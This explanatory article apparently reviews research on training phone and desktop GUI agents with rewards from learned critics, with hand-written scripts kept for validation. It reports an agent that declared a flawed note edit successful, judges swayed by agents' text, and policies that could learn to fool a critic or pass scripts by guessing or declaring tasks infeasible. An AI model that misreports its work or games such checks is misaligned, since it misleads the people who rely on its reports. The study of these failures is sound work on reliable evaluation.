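# Training GUI agents on a learned critic's reward while keeping rule-based evaluators for validation

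## How a GUI agent is trained by reinforcement learning

A GUI agent is a model that carries out tasks in ordinary software by reading the screen and issuing actions such as clicks and keystrokes. GUI stands for graphical user interface, meaning the windows, buttons and menus through which people use phones and computers. Because the agent uses the same interface as a person, it can operate programs that can't be controlled any other way, such as old office software or closed-source phone apps. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which takes in images and text and produces text, and train it further to carry out these tasks.

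A GUI agent can be trained by imitation, learning to reproduce recorded attempts by people or by a stronger model. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why imitation alone falls short. Recordings capture one version of an interface, and interfaces keep changing. A small error also takes the model to a screen that no recording covers, where it is likely to err again, so in the worst case the total error grows with the square of the run's length. Finally, a model that only copies cannot find a better route than the recorded one.

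In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt is scored, and training makes the actions in the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score can come from a hand-written script that inspects the device afterwards, or from a second model that judges the attempt. Scripts are scarce, so some research groups now train on the second model's scores and reserve the scripts for checking whether the agent has really improved.

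### One task on a phone

*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the full record of one attempt at a small phone task. The agent has to open note_SiFbv.txt in Markor, an Android note-taking app, and add "Hello, World!" to the top of the note. At each of the seven steps, the agent receives a screenshot, writes a few sentences of reasoning, states its intended operation, and issues one action in a fixed format, such as a click at given screen coordinates.

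The agent opens the list of apps, types "Markor" into the search bar and taps the icon. In the fourth step it finds and taps the file. It then taps at the start of the text, before an existing line about watering the plants, and types "Hello, world!". In the seventh step it writes that the new text is in place and ends the run with an action that reports success.

The run failed. The agent typed a lowercase "w" where the instruction has a capital, and the review that Li and colleagues describe also lists an unsaved file and a misplaced cursor. The agent mentioned none of these problems in its closing text.

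A *trajectory*, or run, is the record of the screenshots, the actions and the agent's own text from one attempt. The *policy* is the agent model being trained. It assigns probabilities to the possible next actions based on what the agent has seen and done so far. A *rollout* is the process of letting the policy act until the attempt ends. Because the policy draws its actions at random from those probabilities, two rollouts of the same task usually differ. *ClawGUI* (Tang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) runs dozens of emulated phones in parallel to produce rollouts and resets each phone to a clean state before every attempt. A run ends when the agent says it has finished, when it reaches its step limit (50 in Li and colleagues' training), or when the environment breaks down. Rollouts take up most of the time. With 64 emulated phones, Li and colleagues needed about 57 minutes to collect a batch of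 runs and about two minutes to judge a run.

The agent receives an *outcome reward* at the end of a run, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure, and nothing for the steps along the way. According to Hu and colleagues, typical runs take 50 to 200 steps, so a single reward has to guide many decisions. Some systems, including ClawGUI, also score each step, but the outcome reward remains the main signal.

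### From rewards to a changed policy

Most of the studies that matter here use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenWebRL*, who train web agents on live websites, set out the version for tasks with many steps. The policy attempts the same task several times, which gives a group of runs, and each run *i* receives a reward *R*ᵢ. The algorithm then computes an *advantage* for each run:

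*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The advantage measures how much better or worse a run did than the other attempts at the same task. Training raises the probability of the text the agent produced in that run, including its actions, if the advantage is positive, and lowers it if the advantage is negative. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps each update small with a cap, which removes the incentive to change a piece of text further once its probability has risen by 28 percent or fallen by 20 percent.

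Suppose the policy attempts the note task four times. Run A succeeds, run B goes like the run above, with the small "w" and the unsaved file, and runs C and D never find the note. A correct evaluator gives the rewards 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so run A has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failed run has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. If the evaluator wrongly accepts run B, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5.

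| Run | What happened | Correct reward | Advantage | Reward with one error | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Success | 1 | +1.73 | 1 | +1.00 |
| B | Wrong text, file unsaved | 0 | −0.58 | 1 | +1.00 |
| C | Note not found | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |
| D | Note not found | 0 | −0.58 | 0 | −1.00 |

Training now reinforces the failure in run B as strongly as the success in run A. The policy becomes more likely to type the wrong text and to stop without saving, and the reinforcement of run A has fallen from 1.73 to 1.00.

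Wrongly accepting a failed run does more harm on a task that the policy cannot yet do. If all four runs fail and the evaluator accepts one, that failure receives the full +1.73, with no true success in the group to offset it. In groups of eight, the size Wan and colleagues use, a lone accepted run receives about +2.65. If the evaluator instead rejects the only successful run, all four runs get the same reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group. If two runs succeed and the evaluator rejects one, the rejected success gets −0.58 and training discourages it along with the failures.

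Every action in a run receives the same advantage. The first four steps of the failed note run were sound, since the agent found the app and opened the right file, yet under a correct verdict they receive the same −0.58 as the typing error. This tends to even out over many groups, because successful runs contain those steps too. The updates that accumulate are the ones on behaviour that separates accepted runs from rejected ones. An evaluator that keeps making the same mistake therefore trains the policy toward or away from the specific behaviour it misjudges.

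### Training, validation and test

Researchers divide the tasks into three sets. They update the policy's weights using only its rewards on the *training* tasks. They use the *validation* tasks to track progress during training and to make choices such as when to stop or which saved version to keep. Those choices can favour a version that happens to suit the validation tasks, so researchers measure the final result on a separate set of *test* tasks.

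Li and colleagues had a large model generate a pool of phone tasks, then took 96 for training and 64 for validation. The policy ran each training task four times. On the validation tasks, scripts provided the main evaluation, while the model that gave the training reward scored a further subset as an auxiliary signal. Li and colleagues tested the policy on *AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 116 tasks in 20 Android apps, where each task has its own checking script. The note task follows one of the benchmark's templates.

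Wan and colleagues worked on a smaller scale, with desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. They trained a separate policy for each of three domains (the Chrome browser, the Impress presentation program and the operating system), with 12 to 24 training tasks and 12 to 23 test tasks per domain. They describe no separate validation set. They ran the policy on the test tasks every 15 steps during the 75 steps of training and reported the average of all five evaluations, which avoids the upward bias of reporting only the best one. The figures are still noisy because there are so few tasks, and repeated runs of the same set-up had a standard deviation of about two percentage points.

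Dividing up the tasks determines which ones the policy practises on, but not which evaluator scores its runs. Wan and colleagues scored every *training* run twice, once with the model that supplied the reward and once with OSWorld's script, so they could compare the two scores on the same behaviour.

### Two ways to score a run, and why scripts are scarce

A *rule-based evaluator* is a hand-written script that checks the state of the device, file, database or page after a run. For the note task, AndroidWorld's script compares the file's contents with the expected text. It does not use the screenshots, so a run that shows the new line on the screen but leaves the old text in the file scores 0. Such scripts have errors, but an agent cannot raise its score by claiming success.

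A *learned critic* is a model that reads a trajectory and scores its success. Papers also call it a judge, a reward model or a verifier. It needs only the instruction and the record of the run, so one critic can score an edited note, a hotel search and a drawing without new code for each. But it has to infer success from what appeared on screen during the run, and it can misread or overlook the decisive detail.

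Scripts would be the natural choice for training if there were enough of them. Hu and colleagues argue that GUI tasks suit automatic checking better than free text does because they leave objective evidence, such as a web address, a changed page or a database record. Many tasks do leave such evidence, but someone still has to be able to access it and write the check.

Writing these scripts is slow because each one works for only one kind of task. Each AndroidWorld task has its own code for preparing the phone, checking the result and cleaning up. For sending a text message, the code empties the phone's message database before the run, searches it afterwards for a message with the right number and wording, and then empties it again. Random names, dates and texts give each of the 116 templates a practically unlimited number of instances, but these are all variations on the same 116 tasks. Rawles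 and colleagues had a language model draft new question-answering tasks for apps whose logic they had already programmed, but the drafts left out some fields and invented others, and a person had to review them. After the tasks were written, six volunteers worked through the suite and helped find and fix more than 30 bugs.

Wan and colleagues' experiments show that training on a few dozen scripted tasks is possible, but it produces small, specialized agents. Broader training requires a greater variety of tasks. Yang and colleagues used about 2,200 tasks on live websites, and the largest run in *OS-Themis* used 1,024.

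Getting the evidence is the harder problem, because for many tasks a script has no definite end state it can read. Rawles and colleagues chose apps that need no login and keep their data on the device. This makes checking possible but excludes much of what people do on their phones. Tang and colleagues could inspect app data and databases on emulated phones, but physical phones don't give that access, so there they had a model judge the final screen. On live websites, the right answer may change after someone has written it into the script. Wan and colleagues give the example of a question about a company's chief executive, where the answer goes out of date when a new one is appointed. Other tasks, such as drawing a picture, have no fixed answer, so nobody can list the acceptable results in advance.

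Yang and colleagues compare training pipelines for web agents. Every pipeline in their comparison that trains on the open web, including their own, takes its reward from a judge model. The pipelines that combine rule-based rewards with a live environment all run on simulated or self-hosted sites, where the researchers control the pages.

The critic supplies the reward because it can score almost any task. The scripts cover few tasks, so developers use them only to measure progress. Li and colleagues published results from this setup in March 2026, and in July Wan and colleagues measured how far the two scores diverged under several critics. If the critic's score climbs while the scripts' score hardly moves, the policy may have learned to get high scores from the critic without doing the tasks, or the scripts may be rejecting work that a careful person would accept.

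## How a learned critic decides whether a run succeeded

Learned critics differ in which model they use, which parts of a run's record that model is given, and what form its verdict takes. All three affect which runs earn a reward.

### General models and trained judges

The simplest critic is a general vision-language model prompted to judge whether the run succeeded from the instruction, some screenshots and the agent's text. It needs no training data, and the developer can swap in a better model later. OS-Themis is a more elaborate critic of this kind that prompts one general model to play four roles. During agent training, that model came from Alibaba's open Qwen3-VL family.

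Other developers train a model specifically to judge runs. This takes many labelled runs, and the trained judge may not work as well on unfamiliar software. Li and colleagues tested the judge from SEAgent, an earlier project on self-improving computer agents, on runs from five platforms. It recognized only 26 percent of the successful runs as successful.

Broader training data improves a critic. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng et al., 2026) trained OS-Shepherd-9B, a nine-billion-parameter model, on about 97,000 judgments of web, desktop and phone runs. Training raised the share of failed runs that the model caught from 60 to 86 percent, but lowered the share of successful runs that it accepted from 99 to 87 percent. Sun and colleagues estimate that the 51,200 judgments needed for a modest round of reinforcement learning would cost about $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B. However,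 the training labels came from other strong models, and a run was kept only when several of them agreed on it, so a mistake that they all share can pass into the trained critic.

All of these are *outcome critics*, which give one verdict on a whole run. A *step-level critic* judges individual actions. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds to select training data for imitation. Its outcome critic scores the finished run, a second model predicts whether a proposed action is the right next move, and a third checks whether the agent executed a step correctly. Each model's judgments matched those of human annotators about 90 percent of the time.

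Agreement with human labels is a weak test for a step-level critic, because most steps are correct. Wan and colleagues had people label every step in 278 runs, and about 500 of the 5,634 steps were errors. A critic that approved every step would agree with those labels 91 percent of the time and find none of the errors. SeekJudge-9B, the critic they trained, found a third of the errors, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were errors.

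### Finding the evidence and reading it

Wan and colleagues divide judging into two tasks. The critic has to find the screenshot that holds the decisive evidence, and then read the relevant detail correctly. In the failed note-editing run, it has to find the screenshot taken after the typing step and detect the lowercase "w".

Two older methods, which Li and colleagues re-ran for comparison, have trouble with the first job. ZeroGUI shows the model only the last two screenshots. These are enough when the final screen displays the result, but if the agent changes a setting and then closes the window, the evidence is missing.

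DigiRL shows the model one state at a time and accepts the run as soon as one appears to meet the goal. This can catch evidence from the middle of a run, but every extra screen is another chance to accept by mistake. If the model wrongly approved 5 percent of the screens in failed runs, independently of one another, it would accept 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent, of failed runs with 20 screens. Neighbouring screens look alike, so real mistakes are not independent and the true figure would be lower, but longer runs still create more chances for a false acceptance. Because the method stops at the first screen that passes, it also misses any later action that undoes the work.

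Showing the model every screenshot at once makes it harder for the model to judge whether a run succeeded. Wan and colleagues took 123 runs in which a single screenshot settles the question. They always showed the model that screenshot, along with increasing numbers of others from the same run. *Precision*, the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, fell from 56 to 45 percent. The overall score did not fall when they instead added meaningless noise images of the same size, so the competing content caused the problem rather than the length of the input. They ran this test on a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and a larger one might do better.

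OS-Themis and SeekJudge both have the model look at no more than one or two screenshots at a time. OS-Themis picks out the steps that matter and checks each one. SeekJudge first turns the whole run into text, then goes back to individual screenshots when the text leaves a question unanswered.

### OS-Themis on the failed note

Li and colleagues use the note-editing run to show how their four roles work together. The *Selector* reads the instruction and the agent's step-by-step text, then chooses the steps that decide the outcome, called milestones. For each milestone, it writes a goal that a screenshot can confirm. In the note run it chose four milestones: opening the Markor app, opening the right file, placing the cursor at the start, and typing the text. The goal for the typing step was that the exact string "Hello, world!" appear at the top of the note. The Selector had apparently copied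 the agent's wording, including the lowercase "w", instead of the instruction's.

The *Verifier* takes one milestone at a time and compares the screenshots from before and after the step. Its prompt lets it use the agent's reasoning to interpret the purpose of a step, but never as proof that the step worked. It passed all four milestones. After the cursor step, it wrote that a later check should confirm that the agent had typed and saved the text. After the typing step, it did not mention that check, recorded "proper capitalization", and reported that no further checks were necessary. It made this mistake even though its input included the original instruction.

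If the *Judge* rules at this stage, it accepts the run, since every milestone has passed. In the full system, a *Reviewer* first looks for risks that the Selector and Verifier have missed, such as a forgotten save or a repeated click that reverses a change. It is prompted to return at least one issue whenever any doubt remains. Here it raised three issues: the capital letter, the missing save and the position of the cursor. The Selector and Verifier rechecked them, and the Judge then rejected the run.

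The complaint about the cursor is odd, because the Verifier had detected the cursor at the start of the note and the text did end up at the top. The other two complaints were enough to reject this run. In a successful run, however, a mistaken complaint could prevent the agent from receiving the reward.

The Judge can accept a run even if some milestones fail. When Li and colleagues required every milestone to pass, the system accepted only 5 percent of the successful runs. Agents often miss a button or open the wrong menu and then recover, so a failed step is poor evidence of a failed task. The Judge therefore reads the whole exchange between the other roles before giving a reward of 1 or 0. This checking takes a lot of computation, since an average run has seven milestones and needs 14 calls to the model, with about 165,000 tokens (word fragments and pieces of images) of input.

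### SeekJudge's timeline and graded reward

SeekJudge also has four roles, which Wan and colleagues call agents. The *Condense* agent compares the screenshots before and after each step and writes a few lines on what changed. The *Ground* agent takes the raw action, such as a click at coordinates 128, 453, and identifies the button or field there. Together they produce a text timeline of the run, which records what the GUI agent actually hit, even if it was aiming for something else.

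The *Seek* agent reads this timeline. If the timeline leaves something unclear, Seek picks one screenshot and sends a question about it to the *Analyze* agent, which sees only that question and that image. They can repeat this for up to eight rounds. For the note run, Seek could ask for the exact first line of the file after the typing step, and a correct answer would show the small "w".

The inputs are short because most of the run stays as text. For a run with 52 images, the largest single request is about 12,000 tokens in SeekJudge and 48,000 in OS-Themis.

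One nine-billion-parameter model fills all four roles. Wan and colleagues trained it on the outputs of larger models that had followed the same procedure on 10,905 tasks. The main direct human input was a set of about 20 hand-scored runs, which they used to tune the prompt defining success.

At the end, Seek gives the run seven scores from 0 to 100:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Goal infeasibility | How likely it is that nobody could do the task in this environment |
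| Goal ambiguity | How far the instruction is open to different readings |
| Exploration degree | Whether the agent explored as much as the task required |
| Path redundancy | How many of the steps were unnecessary |
| Positive evidence reliability | How strong the evidence is that the agent completed the task correctly |
| Negative evidence reliability | How strong the evidence is that it did not |
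| Completion progress | How much of the task the agent completed correctly |

A small statistical model combines the scores into a single trajectory score, *S*. The version used for training leaves out infeasibility and ambiguity because these are properties of the task and cannot distinguish one attempt at it from another. Wan and colleagues fitted this version to about 1,000 runs of the untrained policy, labeled by OSWorld's scripts, so the scripts indirectly influenced the reward.

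Seek also assigns every step to one of nine classes, each with a fixed value. Completing a part of the task is worth +0.15, an ordinary useful step 0, a detour −0.05, and a harmful wrong action −0.15. The reward for run *i* is

*R*ᵢ = *S*ᵢ + 2 × (average step value in run *i*)

In the failed note run, the typing step would probably count as a wrong action and the other six steps as ordinary. The average step score would be −0.15 / 7, or about −0.021, which would lower the reward by 0.043. The step term can raise or lower the reward by at most 0.3, so the trajectory score usually has more effect.

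A graded reward can give the policy a training signal even when every run in a group fails. If all four runs fail, a correct yes-or-no critic gives them the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from them. SeekJudge might instead score them 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The standard deviation of these rewards is 0.014, so after GRPO's normalization the best failure has an advantage of +1.41 and the worst −1.41. This is useful if the best run got further with the task, but if the scores differ only because of noise, training reinforces that noise as strongly as it would a real difference.

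### Accuracy on recorded runs

Researchers usually test a critic offline, on recorded runs whose outcomes they know. Precision depends on how many of those runs succeeded, so recall and the false-positive rate are more useful for comparing critics. *Recall*, written ρ, is the share of successful runs that the critic accepts. The *false-positive rate*, α, is the share of failed runs that it accepts. The difference ρ − α is the *margin*. A perfect critic has a margin of 100 points, and a critic that accepts runs at random has a margin of 0.

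Li and colleagues assembled 1,409 runs from five existing benchmarks, 700 successful and 709 failed according to the benchmarks' scripts. The table shows the results with the largest Qwen3-VL model (235 billion parameters). The last two columns are calculated from the published precision and recall and the numbers of successful and failed runs.

| Critic | Precision | Recall (ρ) | False-positive rate (α) | Margin |
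|---|---|---|---|---|
| DigiRL | 66.6% | 69.0% | 34% | 35 |
| ZeroGUI, two screenshots | 85.5% | 70.9% | 12% | 59 |
| OS-Themis | 92.8% | 82.3% | 6% | 76 |
| OS-Themis without the Reviewer | 85.7% | 88.4% | 15% | 74 |

DigiRL accepts a third of the failed runs, probably because it needs only one convincing screen to judge a run successful. OS-Themis does better than both older methods on every measure.

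Adding the Reviewer (last row) cuts the false-positive rate from 15 to 6 percent, but it also lowers recall from 88 to 82 percent. The margin rises by only two points, so the Reviewer mostly makes the system stricter and only slightly better at telling success from failure. Li and colleagues also tried a gentler Reviewer that offers suggestions instead of looking for flaws. Its results fell in between, with a precision of 88.7 percent and a recall of 86.4 percent. They chose the strict version to keep false acceptances rare.

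OS-Themis's lead over ZeroGUI may owe a lot to the two-screenshot limit. *Task-Adaptive Rubrics for GUI Reward Modeling* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested both on the same 1,409 runs, with the same model and up to ten screenshots each. ZeroGUI's recall rose to 85.9 percent, with 87.2 percent precision, while OS-Themis had 82.7 percent recall and 90.5 percent precision. Their margins were within a point of each other. Averaged over eight models, ZeroGUI was slightly more accurate, at 85.0 percent against 82.7 percent. The ten-screenshot budget may have held back OS-Themis, which normally looks at two screenshots per milestone. Even so, ZeroGUI's simple prompt comes close to OS-Themis's four-role system on this benchmark when it gets enough screenshots.

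SeekJudge-9B reaches 85.3 percent precision and 85.0 percent recall on these runs, about 70 points above a much smaller model. Wan and colleagues fitted the formula that combines SeekJudge-9B's seven scores partly on this benchmark, which could have inflated the result. When they scored each run with a formula fitted on other runs, the overall result dropped by only half a point.

How strict a model is as a critic can depend greatly on the procedure it is used in, so any description of a model as strict or lenient should name the prompt and the input. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini accepted 3 percent of the successful runs in this benchmark when Li and colleagues used it in ZeroGUI, and 45 percent when they used it in OS-Themis. It accepted 78 percent when Wan and colleagues used it in CUAJudge, a critic that picks out key screenshots and reads them together.

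### The tendency to accept failed runs

The labels in that benchmark come from scripts, which have errors of their own. Sun and colleagues built OSReward with human labels instead. They collected new runs of up to 100 steps on websites, Windows, Ubuntu and Android, using agents from four model families. Three annotators independently judged each run, using all its screenshots, actions and reasoning. All three agreed on 75 percent of the runs, and two senior reviewers settled the rest together. A correct answer counted as a failure if the agent had guessed it instead of finding it in the environment. After discarding 109 problematic runs, Sun and colleagues had 1,019, of which 440 were successes and 579 were failures.

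They then tested 27 general models as judges. Each received the same prompt, the last five screenshots, and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7 percent of the time, and the large Qwen3-VL model was right 74 percent. Qwen3-VL accepted 99 percent of the successes, but also 45 percent of the failures.

Most of the 27 judges wrongly accepted runs more often than they wrongly rejected them. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one overall, and by about two to one among the strongest judges. The most common mistake for every one of them was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete, which accounted for two-thirds of all errors. In one such case, the agent had to run `git status`. The command never appears in the terminal, but the agent's text suggests that the work is done.

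Sun and colleagues also selected 284 especially hard runs, mostly ones on which the annotators had disagreed. Average accuracy fell to about 52 percent. The best judge reached 69.7 percent, which is what a judge would score by rejecting every run, since 70 percent of them are failures. The large Qwen3-VL model caught only 2.5 percent of the failures. These figures overstate how often judges err on ordinary runs, because the selection favours runs that had confused people and the high share of failures lowers the scores of lenient judges. But if a policy can learn to produce failures that look like successes, the judge's accuracy on those runs matters most.

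To see what the verdicts depend on, Sun and colleagues changed one part of the input at a time:

| Change to the judge's input | Average loss of accuracy | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Different choice of screenshots | Under 0.5 points | 5–7% |
| No reasoning text, actions kept | 1.8 points | 11.6% |
| No reasoning or action text | 7.2 points | 22.7% |

Rerunning the same judge with some randomness changed 6 to 9 percent of the verdicts, so the choice of screenshots had no more effect than chance. Varying the number of screenshots from one to sixteen made no consistent difference either. Sun and colleagues conclude that the verdict depends more on the agent's text than on the screen, and that this is why a confident closing claim can fool a judge.

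The first conclusion is well supported, but the screenshot tests always left at least one image in place, so they don't show that judges ignore the screen. Extra screenshots seem to have helped ZeroGUI a lot but did not help here, perhaps because the full text history already covers the earlier steps. The explanation for the leniency is less certain. Much of the useful text is a list of what the agent typed and clicked, which is not a claim of success. Removing the agent's reasoning made the judges slightly less accurate, so on balance the reasoning informs them more than it misleads them. A direct test would change only the closing claim.

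Judges are more likely to mistake a failed run for a success when the run is long. On OSWorld, with scripts as the reference, their false-positive rate was 20 percent on runs of up to 16 steps and 37 percent on longer ones. Combining judges helps little, because they tend to fail on the same runs. A majority vote among the top three was about a point better than the best single judge.

Sun and colleagues left OS-Themis and SeekJudge out of this comparison because specialized critics need their own input formats. Both have safeguards against accepting the agent's claims unchecked, but OS-Themis still depends on the agent's text. On AgentRewardBench, a set of web runs with human labels, OS-Themis had a recall of only 54 percent with the large Qwen3-VL model. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the benchmark's many successful runs that contain actions but no written reasoning.

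### From recorded runs to a policy in training

A critic with good offline results can still be a poor source of reward, partly because a policy in training may succeed much less often than the agents in a benchmark. OS-Themis has a recall of 82 percent and a false-positive rate of 6 percent. When half of all runs succeed, its precision, the share of accepted runs that are real successes, is 93 percent. If only one run in ten succeeds, it accepts about 8 real successes and 6 failures in every 100 runs, and its precision drops to 59 percent. Part of this effect is visible on AgentRewardBench, where about 27 percent of the runs are successes. OS-Themis's precision there is 76 percent, although its false-positive rate is still about 6 percent.

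Offline accuracy also pools runs from different tasks, whereas GRPO compares attempts at the same task. If half the tasks in a benchmark are easy, with a 90 percent success rate, and half are hard, with a 10 percent success rate, a critic that accepts every run on the easy tasks and rejects every run on the hard ones is right 90 percent of the time. It is useless as a reward, though, because it gives every attempt at a task the same score.

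Benchmarks differ from training most in that their recorded runs stay fixed, while a policy in training changes in response to the critic. The agents in these benchmarks had not trained against the critics that later judged them. Suppose a critic always overlooks one kind of failure, which makes up 1 percent of the failed runs in a benchmark. This adds only one percentage point to the critic's false-positive rate, and nobody would notice. In training, the policy learns to produce that failure more often, and the false-positive rate on the new runs rises well above the benchmark figure.

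In one case reported by Wan and colleagues, the offline ranking of two critics was misleading. CUAJudge had a better combined score for precision and recall than OS-Themis on all three of their offline benchmarks, but once policies trained against the two critics, CUAJudge's verdicts drifted much further from the scripts' verdicts. The comparison is not clean, because CUAJudge used GPT-5-mini on two of the benchmarks while OS-Themis used a small Qwen model, and Wan and colleagues do not specify which model CUAJudge used in training.

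## How a rule-based evaluator decides, and where it is wrong

A rule-based evaluator can verify facts that a screenshot shows poorly or not at all. Its accuracy depends on whether its author chose the right facts to check and anticipated the different ways of completing the task.

### Two checks, step by step

One AndroidWorld task asks the agent to create a playlist in the VLC media player, with a given title and given files in a given order. Before the run, the setup code creates these video files in VLC's video folder, along with decoys that do not belong in the playlist. After the run, the evaluation script queries VLC's database for the files in the playlist and compares the result with the list in the task. The run succeeds if the two lists match, and fails if a file is missing, a decoy is included or two files are swapped.

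Rawles and colleagues prefer checking an app's stored data to checking the screen because the data changes less often than the layout. Many Android apps also store data in the same way, so the same checking code can work for several of them. Where the stored data is hard to reach, the script reads the list of text and buttons that Android provides for accessibility tools. For example, the check for a timer task uses this list to confirm that the app displays the right hours, minutes and seconds.

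*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) splits the check for each desktop task between two functions. A *getter* retrieves evidence from the virtual machine the agent used, and an *evaluator function* tests it. For example, when the task is to delete Amazon's cookies from Chrome, the getter retrieves Chrome's cookie data, and the evaluator function returns success if no Amazon cookies remain. For most office tasks, the getter fetches the finished document, and the evaluator function compares it with a reference copy or tests one property, such as the page style. The benchmark's 369 tasks use 134 different evaluation functions, and each task's check took about two hours to write and test.

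Some scripts also give partial credit. AndroidWorld awards half a point to an agent that turns on Wi-Fi but fails to open the requested app, and OSWorld can return a fractional score for a partly completed task. To turn such scores into a pass rate, researchers have to decide how much credit counts as a pass.

### What a script reads and what it leaves out

As with the note task, a confident claim of success or a plausible final screen can't change the result of the playlist or cookie check. There are two exceptions. One is AndroidWorld's question tasks, where the script checks the agent's answer. For example, one task asks how many activities of a certain kind the user did that week, and the script compares the agent's number with the correct count. An agent that guesses the right number passes, although the human annotators in Sun and colleagues' OSReward would have marked the run as a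 failure.

The other exception is a group of 30 OSWorld tasks that nobody can complete, for example because the software lacks the requested feature. The agent passes these by declaring the task infeasible. An agent that immediately declared every task infeasible would therefore pass 8 percent of the benchmark, including 5 of the 24 operating-system tasks and 10 of the 26 tasks in the image editor GIMP.

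Scripts also miss most side effects. AndroidWorld's text-message check tests only for the right message, so it would accept a run in which the agent also sent that message to five other people. The cookie check, as Xie and colleagues describe it, would accept a run that deleted every site's cookies and logged the user out everywhere. Whoever writes a script can guard only against the side effects they anticipate. For example, AndroidWorld's deletion tasks include decoy files and calendar events that should survive, so a script can test whether they are still there.

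Some researchers judge harmful side effects separately from task success, so a run that causes one can still count as a success. In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù and Kazemnejad (2025) had experts answer separate questions about whether a run succeeded and whether it had side effects. Sun and colleagues had annotators first decide whether a run succeeded, then grade the successful runs for changes the user had not asked for.

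### How valid runs fail and failed runs pass

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), an audit of agent benchmarks, sets two conditions for a sound evaluation and turns them into a checklist for benchmark developers. *Task validity* means an agent succeeds at a task if and only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure. *Outcome validity* means the evaluator reports success if and only if the agent succeeded. Passing by a lucky guess or by automatically giving up violates task validity, because the agent doesn't need the relevant ability. Most other script errors violate outcome validity.

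Many of these errors happen because a task has more valid outcomes than its author foresaw, and a script that compares the result with one expected answer rejects the others. Authors can reduce the problem by narrowing the instruction. In AndroidWorld, for example, the agent must give a count as a single integer or separate event titles with commas. Its one drawing task requires only a new drawing with a given name in a given folder, and the script checks that the file exists. That check is fair, but the task tests much less than one that required drawing something in particular.

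Human results give some idea of how strict the scripts are. Two software engineers who attempted the AndroidWorld tasks passed 80 percent of them. Most of their failures came from misinterpreting the instruction or from small mistakes, such as a wrong file extension. A wrong extension is a real failure if the instruction specified one, but some of the misinterpretations may have been reasonable readings that the task's author had not considered. The published figures do not separate these from real failures.

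Application updates also cause errors. To check OSWorld tasks, Xie and colleagues had to decrypt account data in the Thunderbird email program and write an extension for the code editor VS Code that reports its internal settings. Such code can stop working when a new version of the application stores its data differently. OSWorld and AndroidWorld avoid this problem by fixing software versions. AndroidWorld uses Android 13 with fixed versions of its apps, and resets the clock to the same afternoon in October 2023 before every task. This keeps the checks working, but the agent's score measures performance on increasingly old software.

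Live websites change, so a stored answer may become wrong. For some tasks, Xie and colleagues have the getter look up the current value at the time of scoring, such as a paper's citation count. This keeps the expected answer current, but the getter still has to find the number on the page, and a redesign of the site can break it.

The errors so far mostly make scripts reject good runs, but a check that is too weak accepts bad ones. OSWorld's software sometimes saves the open file itself before reading the result, so an agent that edits a document and forgets to save it can still pass. That may be reasonable if the task was only to make the edit, but it is a mistake if the user expected a saved file. A critic that looks for forgotten saves, as OS-Themis's Reviewer does, could reject a run that the script accepts.

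Errors can also come from the task setup. AndroidWorld generates tasks at random, and *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) points out that no automatic procedure confirms that every task is feasible, coherent and non-trivial. Even a perfect agent fails an impossible task, and an agent can pass by doing nothing if the starting state already satisfies the check.

Careful testing removes many of these errors, but not all. For each OSWorld task, two authors who had not written the task tried to complete it and reported problems, including serious cases where the evaluator accepted a wrong result or rejected a correct one. The team then spent more than 400 hours on four more rounds of checks. Xie and colleagues acknowledged that more time and adversarial testing could reduce the errors further.

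Users found and reported more errors after the release. The OSWorld team repaired its evaluators in response, as Wan and colleagues note, and announced the revised benchmark, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. Such repairs can change an agent's score even if the agent stays the same, so a comparison between two agents is sound only if both were scored with the same version of the scripts.

### How often scripts are wrong

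In the largest comparison with human labels, Lù and Kazemnejad collected 1,302 runs on five web benchmarks by agents built on four language models, and an expert reviewed each run. Measured against the experts' verdicts, the benchmarks' own scripts had a precision of 83.8 percent and a recall of 55.9 percent, so they rejected 44 percent of the runs the experts judged successful.

With the set's success rate of about 27 percent, 1,000 such runs would divide roughly as follows:

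| Expert's verdict | Script accepts | Script rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 270 successes | 151 | 119 |
| 730 failures | 29 | 701 |

The scripts give a success rate of 18 percent when the true rate is 27 percent, because they miss about four successes for every failure they accept. They accept about 56 percent of successful runs and about 4 percent of failed ones, a margin of about 52 points.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) finds a similar shortfall on the same set. The scripts' success rates differ from those given by human evaluation by 9.8 points on average, compared with 5.9 points for the paper's own critic, WebJudge, running on GPT-4o. This comparison can make an evaluator look more accurate than it is, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An evaluator that wrongly accepts 100 runs and wrongly rejects 100 others still produces the right success rate.

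Precision and recall do not have this weakness, and they also show that a critic can outperform the scripts on these web tasks. The last two columns below are calculated from the published figures and the 27 percent success rate.

| Evaluator | Precision | Recall (ρ) | False-positive rate (α) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% | 4% | 52 |
| SeekJudge-9B | 74.2% | 79.2% | 10% | 69 |
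| CUAJudge with GPT-5-mini | 75.2% | 53.6% | 7% | 47 |
| OS-Themis with Qwen3-VL-8B | 73.1% | 42.4% | 6% | 37 |

SeekJudge-9B separates success from failure better than the scripts do, but it accepts more than twice as many failures. The scripts do better than the other two critics on every measure.

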